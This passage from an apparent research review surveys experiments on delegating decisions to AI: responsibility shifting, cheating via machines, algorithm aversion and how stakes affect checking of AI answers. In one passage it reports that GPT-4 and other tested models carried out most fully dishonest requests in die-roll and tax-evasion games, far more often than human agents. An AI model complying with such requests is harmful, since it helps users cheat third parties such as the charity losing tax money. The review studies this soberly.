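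*The Effects of Situational and Individual Factors on Algorithm Acceptance* (Utz, Wolfers and Göritz, 2021) reports a preregistered online experiment on the same contrast between deciders and affected people, conducted with 1,127 German adults during the COVID-19 pandemic. Participants imagined either making a decision or being affected by it, in scenarios about ventilators for patients, financial support for struggling businesses and curfews for people at high risk from the virus. Their role made a significant difference only in the ventilator scenario.

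*Algorithms Aid Decision-Making During Pandemic* (Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien, 2021) reports that in the ventilator scenario, participants were more willing to get an initial assessment from an algorithm when they played the physician than when they played the patient. This difference is in the direction the third-party claim predicts, in a scenario where a mistake could kill someone else. But participants as a whole also liked algorithms least in this scenario, which is closer to what the willingness brake predicts.

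It isn't clear that the physicians in this scenario were delegating too much, or even delegating at all. A physician who reads an algorithm's assessment and then makes up their own mind has done more checking than one who never consulted it. The risk is that physicians begin to approve assessments without thinking, which the experiment didn't test. The roles differ in power as well as in who bears the loss. Only the physician can overrule a bad assessment, so a patient might reasonably be more wary, even with a physician who cares about them a great deal.

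People affected by a decision also differ in how they feel about algorithms. In *Aversion to hiring algorithms* (Dargnies, Hakimov and Kübler, 2022), participants did work tasks and then chose whether a human manager or an algorithm would decide between them and another worker. In the baseline version, they chose the manager more often. This contrasts with Freisinger and Schneider's finding on layoffs, so managers who refuse to use AI may be either overriding or following the wishes of the people they decide about.

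### Other people's savings and everyday tasks

In an experiment by a master's student at the London School of Economics, 384 UK adults each read about a hypothetical high-stakes or low-stakes investment of either their own savings or somebody else's. They said what share of the savings they would invest, received advice from either a human adviser or an AI, and could then revise their answer. The student measured how far they moved towards the advice, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for adopting it completely.

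Participants gave human advice an average weight of 0.61 and AI advice 0.45. Neither the size of the stakes nor whose money was at stake significantly affected how they used the AI's advice. They gave it a weight of 0.43 when deciding about their own money and 0.47 when deciding about other people's. A rough 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from −0.08 to 0.16, so a large effect is unlikely but a modest one is possible. The experiment also comes from a single master's thesis and used imaginary money, so it isn't enough to establish that ownership doesn't matter.

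The stakes also differed less than the student intended, because participants invested 42% of the savings in the low-stakes scenario and only 25% in the high-stakes one. Investing less reduced their risk before the AI gave any advice, and someone who has already limited the possible loss has less reason to be suspicious of the adviser.

Two other results are more suggestive. Before receiving any advice, participants took more risk with other people's money, investing 39% of others' savings but 28% of their own. In the high-stakes scenario, they gave human advice a weight of 0.73 when investing for someone else and 0.51 when investing for themselves, while AI advice showed no similar increase. We would expect this if people like to share responsibility for someone else's losses and feel they can share it with a human but not with software. The student hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs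 replication.

Researchers who study risk-taking without AI disagree on whether people take more risk for others than for themselves. *I Choose For You* (2026) cites one experiment in which they took more and another in which they took less. It gives more weight to choices where the chooser has a personal stake ("skin in the game") than to choices where they don't, because people's behaviour in the former was more stable across tasks. Participants in the investment scenarios had no stake, even when they imagined using their own savings. Real delegators usually have something at stake, such as a client they could lose or a car they could damage.

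*Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) provides a newer comparison. Its 121 participants, from the US and the UK, watched three chatbots advise on eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to go to a friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. The chatbots differed in whether their recommendations, their reasons or both matched the participant's own values. For six new tasks, participants then said which chatbot, if any, they would consult and which, if any, they would allow to act for them.

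Three of the tasks were personal: a conflict with someone close, a hostile public comment and an apology. The other three affected other people: giving to charity, screening job applicants and moderating an online forum. Participants refused to let any chatbot act in 37% of the 363 personal choices and 40% of the 363 choices affecting others, a difference of about 11 choices. Refusals depended far more on how much the chatbot would do than on whom it would affect. Across all six tasks, they rose from 12% when participants would only consult the chatbot to 38% when it would act alone.

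This comparison was exploratory, and the tasks differ in many ways besides who is affected. Even the personal tasks could affect other people, since a clumsy apology can hurt the person who receives it. Still, participants showed no sign of being less careful when job applicants or forum users would bear the consequences.

Participants had never seen the chatbots screen an applicant or moderate a forum, yet they let one act in about 60% of the choices affecting others. When they did, they picked each of the three about a third of the time, although one of the three had, in all eight dilemmas, recommended against the option their values favoured. They may reasonably have thought that they could learn little from advice about birthday parties about how a chatbot would screen CVs, but then they had very little basis for letting it act. They divided their choices just as evenly for the personal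 tasks, so if they were careless, they were no more careful when choosing for themselves.

### Who was at risk, and whether anyone checked

Sorting the experiments by the other person's role makes the results look a little less contradictory.

| The other person | Experiment | Difference from deciding for oneself, or from being the person affected |
|---|---|---|
| Someone the participant acts for | Hotel bookings, Steffel and colleagues | More delegation, to a human |
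| | Medical care, Longoni and colleagues | No resistance to AI for an average patient |
| | Ventilators, Utz and colleagues | Physicians more open to an algorithm than patients |
| | Savings, master's thesis | No significant difference in the use of AI advice |
| Someone the decision is about | Layoffs, Freisinger and Schneider | Less willingness to use AI |
| | Applicants, charities and forum users, Park and colleagues | Almost no difference |
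| Another person using the AI | Vehicle automation, Agarwal and colleagues | More automation for others |

People acting on someone's behalf were sometimes more open to AI than people deciding for themselves or subject to the decision. None of the experiments about an employee or a job applicant found this, possibly because the people deciding expect to feel guilty about rejecting or dismissing someone. But two studies are too few to establish a pattern, and Park and colleagues' tasks weren't matched.

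The experiments in the table don't test whether people forget that a stranger could get hurt, which is a different problem from caring less about that stranger. The patient, the employee and the job applicant are all the subject of the decision, so the participant has to think about them in order to make it. A driver who switches on an assistance system is thinking about getting home, and may not think about pedestrians or cyclists at all.

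None of these experiments measured over-delegation, either. They recorded how willing people were to use AI, which option they chose or how much weight they gave to advice, but not whether they checked the AI's work enough. Longoni and colleagues came closest because they told participants how accurate the providers were. But they asked which provider people wanted, not how closely anyone should check its work, and choosing an AI that is as accurate as a human isn't over-delegation, whether the patient is oneself or someone else.

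A small change to the design of these experiments would help identify over-delegation. Suppose an AI reads a scan with a 3% chance of an error that would cost the patient $20,000, and a specialist's second reading catches every error. The second reading is worth up to $600 for any patient. Participants who would pay $400 for it when the scan is their own, but not when it is a stranger's, would be over-delegating the stranger's scan. Asking them how often they expect the AI to err on each scan would show whether they trusted it more with the stranger's scan or cared less about the stranger's loss.

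## Experiments on shifting responsibility to a machine

Responsibility shifting means delegating a decision to feel less responsible for the outcome, or so that others hold you less responsible. It would explain why participants in the hotel experiments passed a boss's booking to an office manager even when the boss would never find out. Unlike the manager, an AI can't be held responsible for a choice, but people might still feel less responsible after delegating the choice to it.

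Researchers first studied this behaviour with human delegates. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews experiments by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) and others, in which delegating led to more selfish choices and lighter punishment from third parties. Blame can shift even to a delegate who hardly deserves it. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) cites two experiments that found this, one in which the delegate had no real power and another in which delegating had already ruled out a moral outcome.

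People who delegate can also lose credit. Argenton, Potters and Yang (2022) found in *Receiving credit* that people earned higher rewards for making a fair decision themselves than for having a delegate make it. Delegating therefore makes more sense for someone who expects criticism than for someone who expects thanks.

### A real donation and two kinds of delegate

Hüholt and Szech gave participants a choice that couldn't affect their own pay. By default, the researchers would donate $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for one child's mosquito net. Participants could switch this to a $7 donation to Helen Keller International, enough to give seven children vitamin A supplements. They had 20 seconds to choose, and the researchers carried out the decisions of about one participant in ten.

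Before the countdown started, some participants could delegate the choice to an AI, and the others could delegate it to another participant, whose own choice the researchers would copy. Anyone who delegated would never learn which charity got the money.

The first study had 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe. Of those who could delegate to an AI, 17% did, compared with 6.75% of those who could delegate to a human. The delegation rate was not significantly different among participants who had to choose which of two donation vouchers to destroy. Among people who found the choice very difficult, 23.7% delegated, compared with 9.8% of those who found it very easy.

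Of those who delegated to a human, 44% (12 people) mentioned a wish to hand over responsibility, compared with only 19% (13 people) of those who delegated to the AI. So about as many people gave this reason for delegating to the AI as to the human. Trust differed far more, with 30 people saying the AI would make a better decision and just one saying so of the human. If these reasons are taken at face value, most of the extra delegation to the AI came from people who thought it would choose well.

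They had little basis for thinking so. The researchers had told them nothing about how the AI worked, and it was in fact a neural network trained to imitate participants who had made the choice themselves.

### Believing in the AI when it is convenient

The second study tested whether this trust was sincere. Its roughly 4,800 participants, from Germany and the US, were again more willing to delegate to an AI (27.8%) than to a human (18.3%). This time, Hüholt and Szech also varied whether the donation was real or hypothetical. Afterwards, all participants, including those who could delegate only to a human, rated how well AI can make such decisions.

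| Delegate | Donation | Share who delegated | Average rating of AI's ability (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Hypothetical | 25.9% | 2.63 |
| AI | Real | 29.7% | 2.81 |
| Human | Hypothetical | 20.7% | 2.47 |
| Human | Real | 15.9% | 2.47 |

Making the donation real raised delegation to the AI by about four percentage points and lowered delegation to humans by about five. People who kept the real decision had to face the countdown, while those who kept the hypothetical one never had to choose a charity. This difference in effort was the same whether the delegate was an AI or a human, so a wish to avoid effort can't explain why delegation rose for one and fell for the other. Hüholt and Szech suggest that people facing a real moral choice feel that if a human is going to decide, they should do it themselves. An AI is a different kind of decision-maker, so people can tell themselves that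 they are using it because it is the better method, not to evade the choice.

The ratings fit this account. Making the donation real raised people's opinion of AI only when they could delegate to it. A settled opinion about what AI can do shouldn't depend on whether delegation is possible. Hüholt and Szech infer that participants talked themselves into a higher opinion of the AI because they wanted to use it. They compare this to "moral wiggle room", uncertainty that lets people act in their own interest while still thinking well of themselves.

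The extra delegators alone don't account for the higher ratings. People who delegated to the AI rated it about 0.73 points higher than others did, but their share rose by only four percentage points. That should have raised the average rating by about 0.03 points, whereas it actually rose by 0.18. However, a more innocent explanation may be that participants thought researchers who let an AI give away real money must consider it competent. The effect was also small, and the average rating stayed below the midpoint of the scale.

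If Hüholt and Szech are right, the perceived error rate depends partly on what the delegator would like to believe. In the economic model, caring too little about a stranger's loss and underestimating the AI's errors were separate causes of over-delegation. On their account, the discomfort of deciding for a stranger causes the underestimate. Publishing the AI's true error rate might then reduce over-delegation more than the model implied, because delegators need some uncertainty about the rate to persuade themselves that it is low.

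The results are also some evidence against the idea that higher stakes make people less willing to use an AI, since participants became more willing when their decisions had consequences. But those consequences affected children they would never meet, so the study doesn't show how people behave when the loss would be their own.

### Cheating through a machine

*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments on whether people cheat more when a machine does the cheating for them. Several used a standard task in which participants see a die roll and report the number, earning one cent for each point they report. Over ten rolls, honest reports earn 35 cents on average, and reporting a six every time earns 60.

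In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate the reporting to a machine through one of three interfaces.

| How participants reported their rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported each roll themselves | 95% |
| Wrote rules saying what the machine should report for each number | About 75% |
| Picked honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest data to train the machine | About 50% |
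| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Participants cheated more when they could give the machine vaguer instructions. To cheat by writing rules, they had to tell it explicitly to misreport a die roll, such as reporting a one as a six. Those who turned a dial towards profit didn't have to spell out the lie. Even so, writing rules led to noticeably more cheating than reporting in person, which the researchers hadn't expected.

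A second experiment, with 801 people, let participants choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, whichever interface they had, and they cheated at about the same rates as people required to delegate in the first experiment. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, the vaguer interfaces didn't attract more delegators. So there is no sign that participants delegated because an interface was vague, though those who delegated did take advantage of the vagueness.

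Cheating in the die-roll task takes money only from the research budget. Later experiments used a tax game with a more sympathetic victim. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then had their income declared for a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI. On average, they intended the human to declare 85.0% of their income and the AI 82.9%, a small but statistically significant difference. On earnings of $10, the Red Cross would lose about 53 cents through the human and 60 cents through the AI. In the die-roll task, about a quarter of written instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

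These comparisons matter for the third-party claim because they separate the effect of using a machine from the effect of using a vague interface. People treated a machine and a human agent almost the same when the instructions took the same form.

However, GPT-4 complied with dishonest requests far more often than human agents did. In a summary published under the same title, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development reports that GPT-4 carried out 93% of fully dishonest requests in the die-roll task, compared with 42% for human agents. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. GPT-4 and the other models tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. A human assistant's conscience protects third parties to some extent, and a delegator who switches to an obedient machine removes that protection even if their own intentions stay the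 same.

Tontrup and Sprigman, in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, used a dictator game, in which one person divides $10 between themselves and a recipient who has no say, so any gain for the divider is a loss for the recipient. Dividers could have ChatGPT carry out the transfer by sending the recipient a payment code, but this made the experiment take much longer. About 35% did so anyway, and they gave significantly less.

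Participants with more general concern for others were significantly more likely to involve ChatGPT. This is evidence against the explanation that transfers were smaller because selfish people chose to use it, without any shifting of responsibility. Participants who held the AI more responsible for the transfer were also more likely to involve it. These results make sense if people who feel guilty about keeping money have the most to gain from sharing the guilt. If so, being kind doesn't necessarily make someone a safe delegator.

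People may also behave worse when a machine's decision has many contributors. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) used participants' choices to train an algorithm. Reducing each person's influence on the algorithm increased the share of selfish choices.

### Blame from others and blame from oneself

Shifting responsibility works better if other people accept it. Feier and colleagues tested this with 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles and then decided whether to submit their own answers or a delegate's. One submitted answer, picked at random, determined whether a stranger received a bonus. The delegate was either another participant or an algorithm built to perform as well as the participants. Before choosing, participants could see how often the delegate made mistakes.

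The stranger could then add up to €4 to the decision-maker's pay or take up to €4 away, depending on the decision-maker's choice and its outcome. When the answer was wrong, strangers gave an average of €0.85 to people who had used their own work and €1.30 to people who had relied on the algorithm. When the delegate was human, the averages were €0.73 for people who had used their own work and €0.83 for people who had delegated, and the difference wasn't significant. Strangers rewarded even wrong answers on average, so "punishment" here mostly means a smaller reward.

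This is weak evidence that delegating to a machine deflects blame better than delegating to a person. The 44-cent difference for the algorithm was barely significant (p = 0.041), and Feier and colleagues report no test of whether it was larger than the 10-cent difference for the human. A rough calculation from their figures gives a p-value of about 0.2 for that comparison.

Participants didn't seem to exploit the leniency, either. When the delegate was the algorithm, 56% delegated, compared with 46% when it was human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their decisions depended mainly on how well they thought they had done themselves. Each extra mistake they believed they had made raised their odds of delegating by about half. Because the delegate was about as good as the average participant, the stranger was better off if people who had done worse than average delegated. Delegation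 rates of around half were therefore roughly what was best for the stranger.

This is significant evidence against the third-party claim. Participants knew the delegate's record and seem to have delegated sensibly, even though a stranger stood to lose from an honest mistake. But they also knew that the stranger could dock their pay, which many real victims of AI errors can't do.

Dong and Bocian (2024), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, ran three preregistered studies, with 1,259 participants, on wrongs that involved both a human and an AI. Participants held the AI more responsible when they were the human wrongdoer than when someone else was. A delegator may therefore feel excused because an AI was involved, while other people still hold them responsible.

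The evidence on responsibility and guilt is mixed. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, had people play a modified dictator game with a partner who shared the decision. People felt as responsible and guilty with a machine partner as with a human one, and the effect on their choices was small and not significant. In Hüholt and Szech's second study, people who delegated felt less responsible than those who didn't, especially if they had delegated to the AI. But people who already felt less responsible may have been more inclined to delegate.

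In *Rage against the machine*, Gogoll and Uhl (2018) found that participants hesitated to give a machine tasks that affected third parties, and that observers were relatively critical of those who did. Hüholt and Szech add that these observers rewarded people less for delegating to a machine than to a human. Neither distrust of the machine nor doubts about its usefulness explained the pattern, so Gogoll and Uhl suggest that people may simply dislike using machines for moral tasks.

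*Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (Niszczota and Antoniou, 2026) asked 2,658 people in the UK and US to judge behaviour in games about dividing money. Participants earned a bonus for matching the most common answer, which encouraged them to report the prevailing norm instead of a private opinion. They rated the same split as less appropriate when a language model made it on someone's behalf than when a person made it, although the most common answer didn't change. They also considered it more acceptable to reject a machine's offer than a human's.

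People may forgive a delegator whose machine fails at a puzzle but not one who lets a machine decide how much someone else gets, which would reconcile these results. Gogoll and Uhl's findings don't fit this explanation neatly, because their task was mathematical and didn't involve deciding how generous to be. These results don't justify assuming either that using AI protects a delegator from blame or that the fear of looking callous will keep people from using it.

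### When acting through a machine makes people fairer

Some experiments have found the opposite of moral distance. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) showed that people programmed autonomous vehicles to behave more cooperatively than they themselves behaved when driving. In one dilemma, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, participants chose whether to turn off the air conditioning to save energy, and they were more likely to turn it off when programming the car.

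*Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (USC Institute for Creative Technologies, 2019) describes research with 1,225 volunteers. The researchers had expected machines to make people more selfish, but found that people made less selfish decisions when they programmed a machine in advance. They concluded that programming makes short-term rewards less prominent in people's minds. For example, someone programming a car beforehand doesn't feel the heat that a driver feels at a red light on a hot day.

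This contradicts Köbis and colleagues' results less directly than it seems to. A few extra cents are about as tempting in advance as in the moment, so planning ahead protects people less against that sort of temptation. The programmers also had to decide what the car would do, whereas participants who turned the dial towards profit could avoid spelling anything out. But writing explicit rules still reduced honesty in the die-roll task, so being explicit isn't enough to keep people honest.

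Deciding through a machine can also help groups. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2022) had participants contribute to a common effort to avoid a shared loss. Groups cooperated more, and succeeded more often, when artificial agents played on the participants' behalf. Participants had wrongly expected the agents to contribute less than people.

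The direction of the effect seems to depend on the game. RC Trust's *When cooperation is handed to an algorithm* reports early results from a project planned to include 3,200 participants. Delegating to AI made people more generous in the dictator game, contrary to what Tontrup and Sprigman found, but less cooperative in three other games, including the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which a player's earnings also depend on the other player's choice. Across all the games, participants treated delegation mainly as a way to earn more. Machines therefore do not generally make people treat others worse, and a prediction about a particular product would have to account for who profits from it and how users give it instructions.

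### From shifting responsibility to skipping checks

Most people in the donation experiments didn't shift responsibility. In the first study, 83% of those who could delegate to the AI kept the decision, as did 70% of those facing a real donation in the second. After Köbis and colleagues' participants had tried both doing the task and delegating it, 74% said they would rather do it themselves in future. This preference was strongest among honest participants. If everyone acted on their preference, cheats would make up a larger share of the people who still delegated.

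None of these experiments compares delegators who would bear a loss with delegators who wouldn't. The donation in Hüholt and Szech's experiment had no effect on participants' own pay, and they might have preferred the AI just as strongly if the money had been their own. In the die-roll, tax and dictator games, participants profited from someone else's loss, and in the vehicle and collective-risk games everyone shared the loss.

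Cheating through a machine is also different from trusting it carelessly. Someone who turns the dial to maximum profit wants false reports and gets them, whereas a lawyer who files an AI's invented precedents wanted real ones. The cheater might check the machine's work closely to make sure of the profit, while an honest lawyer might not check at all. Köbis and colleagues' results are therefore better evidence that people misuse AI at others' expense than that they over-delegate to it. They bear on over-delegation only to the extent that people who like to leave the details vague also prefer not to look at them. The donation experiments can't show whether people have that preference, because participants who delegated had no chance to review the AI's choice.

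Shifting responsibility needn't lead to over-delegation, either, because fear of blame can make people check too much. The delegator in the earlier example treated a stranger's $20,000 loss as if it were $25,000, including $10,000 for avoiding blame. At the AI's 2.5% error rate, a check was worth $625 to the delegator, who made it at a cost of $600 even though the stranger's loss justified spending only $500. If using a machine removes a fifth of the blame, the check is worth only $575 to the delegator, who correctly stops making it.

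If the AI errs 3.5% of the time, the check prevents an expected loss of $700 and is worth making. A delegator who lost a fifth of the blame would still make the check, because it would be worth $805 to them. They would also make it if they convinced themselves that the error rate was 2.5%, because it would still seem to be worth $625. But if both happened, the check would seem to be worth only $575, and the delegator would skip it at the stranger's expense.

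## Experiments that raise the stakes

The willingness brake predicts that people become more careful with AI as the possible loss grows. A hospital that worries about missed tumours can refuse to let an AI read its scans, or it can use the AI and have a radiologist reread more of them. If the AI misses fewer tumours than radiologists do, refusing to use it will lead to more deaths, while rereading the scans may prevent some.

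Researchers have mostly studied the two decisions separately: whether to use the AI at all, and how carefully to check its answers.

### Whether to use the AI at all

Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm even when you know the algorithm does better. In *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023) tested whether people overcome this aversion when errors could be grave. They expected people would, because most of us think harder about important choices.

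The 143 participants, all students at a German university, each imagined running a business and decided whether an algorithm or human experts should provide its service. The students knew that the algorithm succeeded 70% of the time and the humans 60%. A card drawn from a pack determined whether the service succeeded, and the student earned €4 if it did. Choosing the humans therefore cost a student 40 cents on average, whatever the service was.

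Errors could do grave harm in three of the services, which were driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. For these, 50.7% of students chose the algorithm, compared with 70.8% for matchmaking, recipes and weather forecasts, where errors would be trivial. The difference is statistically significant, but because there were so few participants, its rough 95% confidence interval is wide, from 4 to 36 percentage points.

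The serious harms would have fallen on passengers, patients and defendants, while the students' pay stayed the same. So they held back from using AI because other people had more to lose. This is evidence against the third-party claim, at least for the decision to use AI or not. But the victims were imaginary, and protecting them cost only 40 cents.

Holding back from the algorithm also protected them less well, because at those success rates human experts would fail on 400 of every 1,000 scans and the algorithm on 300. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to hold back from error-prone AI, but the students held back from an algorithm that made fewer errors than the human experts.

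Both options also meant handing over the work with no chance to check it. The students may have wanted someone who could answer for a failure, like the office manager in the hotel experiments. If so, their choices reflect who they thought should be responsible for grave decisions more than how risky they thought the algorithm was.

On a scale from 0 to 10, students rated the gravity of recipe selection at 7.87 on average, not far below the 8.68 for criminal case files. The six services also differ in ways other than gravity. Filiz and colleagues tested all ten ways to split them into two groups of three. Only the split by gravity gave a significant difference (p = 0.014), but the split by how widely people already use algorithms for each service came close (p = 0.056).

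Some of the same researchers tried to fix this problem in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision* (Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues, 2026). They gave 150 students a single scenario in which a company needed outside advice on a complex decision. The success rates were again 70% for the algorithm and 60% for the human, and students earned €1 for a success. Half the students read that the decision would barely affect the company's profits, and half read that failure could threaten its existence. In the first group, 17% chose the human consultant, compared with 31% in the second.

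That difference falls just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.056). The paper emphasizes the 99 business students, among whom the share choosing the human rose from 12% when little was at stake to 36% when a lot was (p = 0.008). But subtracting them from the totals shows that the share fell among the other 51 students, from 7 of 23 (30%) to 6 of 28 (21%). Perhaps the business students found the scenario more vivid, or perhaps the true effect is small and their result was partly luck.

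In both experiments, the larger loss fell on somebody else. Bizer, Filiz and colleagues (2024), in *Casting out the devil with Beelzebub?*, came closer to putting students' own money at risk. Their 200 participants first did 50 rounds of a tedious coding task. Half received a €5 note and then had to make an investment that might lose €3. The others received €2 and might gain €3. Participants chose between an algorithm, which gave a 70% chance of the better outcome, and a human expert, who gave a 60% chance. Although both groups could end up with either €2 or €5, 23% of those facing a loss chose the human, compared with 9% of those hoping for a gain.

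The result from Bizer and colleagues suggests that a threat to people's own money makes them more reluctant to use an algorithm. They had predicted the opposite, since someone who hates losing money should choose the option less likely to lose it. Their experiment doesn't show what happens when the sum grows, because only the description changed. They also cite an experiment by Lin and colleagues (2023) in which the difference between gains and losses affected trust in human advice but not in a computer's. Bizer and colleagues ran their experiment in the same laboratory and the same two weeks as the company experiment, so the two are not entirely independent evidence.

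Some studies did not find that higher stakes make people less willing to use AI. The master's thesis on investing savings found no significant effect of the stakes on how people used AI advice, and Hüholt and Szech's participants delegated to an AI slightly more when the donation was real.

*To err is human, not algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) is also often listed on the sceptical side. Participants read about John, whom either a human or an algorithm had wrongly turned down for a job or a mortgage. The consequences for him were mild in some versions and severe in others. The 709 people in the main analysis reacted more negatively to the algorithm than to the human on several measures. Agreement that one should stop using the algorithm averaged 3.38 out of 5, compared with 2.44 for firing the human. More severe consequences did not widen these gaps.

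This conflicts less with the experiments above than it seems to, because Renier and colleagues measured how people react after an error, whereas the students chose a provider before knowing whether it would fail. People may be angry at an algorithm's mistake whatever its size and still worry more beforehand about mistakes that could kill someone. Firing a person is also much harsher than switching off software, so those two ratings would probably differ even if people thought the errors were equally bad.

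If people are more reluctant to use AI when the stakes are high, that reluctance may not last. Bizer and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people accepted an imperfect algorithm more readily once they could adjust its forecasts slightly. In others, aversion faded with repeated tasks, constant feedback and payment for accuracy. Users can edit the output of most AI tools and use them every day. People who make a single choice in a laboratory, and can't edit the output, may therefore be more reluctant than they would be after a month with a coding agent.

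### How carefully to check it

In the economic model, a larger loss gives the delegator more reason to check. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, apply similar reasoning to a person who can either accept an AI's answer or make the effort to work out their own. This person will accept the AI's answer even when their own would be more likely to be right, as long as the difference in accuracy is smaller than

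*effort* / (*reward for a right answer* + *penalty for a wrong one*).

If avoiding the effort is worth 5 cents to people and the reward and penalty add up to 50 cents, they will accept an AI that is up to 10 percentage points less accurate than they are. If the reward and penalty add up to $5, they will accept a gap of only one point. This assumes that people know their own accuracy and the AI's.

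Shaw and Nave (2026) ran a closely related experiment, the third study in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. In it, 450 people solved seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. On six of the puzzles, they could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, at random. About half the participants earned $0.20 and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and found out immediately after each puzzle whether they were right. The rest got neither bonuses nor feedback.

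With money and feedback, participants who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its faulty answers, compared with 20.0% when they had neither. They also followed slightly more of its correct answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they hadn't just become more suspicious of the chatbot overall. But they still followed most of its faulty answers. When the chatbot was set to be wrong, participants with money and feedback solved 45.5% of the puzzles, compared with 64.2% when they had no chatbot.

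The study can't show how much of the improvement came from the stakes, because no participant received only the money or only the feedback. The money raised the cost of a mistake, while the feedback gave participants a chance to notice that the chatbot was wrong about half the time. In terms of the economic model, the feedback could have raised their estimate of the chatbot's error rate, which would have made them more careful even without the money.

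The sums were also so small that following the chatbot may have been sensible. Someone who solves 64% of the puzzles alone, but accepts every answer from a chatbot that is right half the time, loses 14 percentage points of accuracy. At $0.20 per puzzle, they lose less than 3 cents per puzzle on average, along with a slightly better chance in the lottery. Many people would pay that much to avoid solving a puzzle. The result therefore shows that incentives and feedback can make people more careful, but it is little evidence of how carefully people would check an AI that could lose them their savings.

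Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, varied the payment and gave no feedback. They asked six obscure questions about films, such as what vehicle a character drives, chosen so that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always be wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one and got nothing for declining, while the others' pay did not depend on their answers. Three of the experiments, with about 2,500 participants in total, compared these two payment schemes. The figures below are for people who had access to the AI.

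| How the AI's answers appeared | Questions on which people asked the AI, without and with payment | Right answers, without and with payment | Declined to answer, without and with payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| On request | 5.44 and 4.93 of six | 10% and 17% | 1% and 2% |
| On request, with a payment reminder at each question | 5.27 and 4.53 of six | 11% and 16% | 2% and 8% |
| Automatically, with the same reminder | Not applicable | 7% and 14% | 1% and 7% |

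Payment reduced how often people asked the AI by 9% in the first of these experiments and 14% in the second. The last experiment is the most useful for studying checking because participants always saw the AI's answer, so they can only have done better by rejecting it more often. Even a stake of 10 cents therefore made some people less willing to accept the AI's answers.

But the payments did not make people nearly careful enough. With payment and reminders, participants who could ask the AI got 16% of the questions right, declined 8%, and got 76% wrong. At those rates, they would lose about 36 cents over the six questions. Participants without the AI would lose about 3 cents, mainly because they declined 41% of the questions.

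The most likely explanation for this is that participants didn't realise how often the AI was wrong. Answering was worthwhile only if they had a better than even chance of being right. In the experiment that asked about confidence, people with both the AI and the payments rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average, but they were right only 17% of the time. Payment had no significant effect on confidence. If people believe that an error is unlikely, making it more expensive gives them only a little more reason to look for it. Laziness can't explain the result, because typing "I don't know" six times would have taken almost no effort and cost nothing. Nor can indifference to other people, since participants bore the whole loss themselves.

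An AI that is nearly always wrong is an unusual thing to test. Marcoccia and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often answered most of the film questions correctly, though all three failed on the vehicle question. They note that nobody has yet tested whether people are as reluctant to say "I don't know" when the AI is usually right. It is also unclear whether higher stakes would help people catch a better model's rarer mistakes.

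Higher stakes can even increase over-reliance on AI. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, had 52 people diagnose a made-up bone disease in X-rays of creatures built from blocks, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of the 40 images. One group could earn a £1.50 bonus and read that the disease was mild. The other could earn £4.50, had to be more accurate to keep it, and read that the disease was life-threatening. The second group took longer over each image but made more mistakes when the AI was wrong. When participants first answered correctly and then saw wrong AI advice, the typical person in the high-stakes group kept their answer 33% of the time, compared with 42% in the low-stakes group (p = 0.054).

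With only 52 participants, this result could easily be a fluke. The two groups also rated the task as equally important, so it isn't certain that the frightening description had any effect. But there is a plausible explanation. Someone who rethinks one of Shaw and Nave's puzzles has a good chance of seeing why the tempting answer is wrong, while someone who looks longer at a confusing X-ray may only become less sure and then defer to the AI. If that is right, higher stakes improve checking only when people can tell a good answer from a bad one. Johnson suggests that spreading the responsibility may also play a part.

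### Paying for checks and holding people accountable

Employers could reward checking directly instead of raising the penalty for mistakes. Holstein and colleagues tried this with 180 people who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted images. For each image, participants could accept the AI's label or choose their own. Maximum pay was the same for everyone, but in two of the three groups, part of it was a bonus for correct answers that participants had worked out themselves.

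Without a bonus, people accepted the AI's label without trying the image themselves about 50% of the time. A bonus on every image cut this to 13%, and a bonus only on images where the AI was unsure cut it to 20%. But accuracy barely changed. It was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with a bonus on every image, and 65.3% with a bonus only where the AI was unsure. One reason is that many participants said they would solve an image themselves and then gave the AI's answer anyway. The rate was 45% when every image carried a bonus and 17% when none did. Some of these participants will have agreed with the AI, but others admitted that they were doing it for the money.

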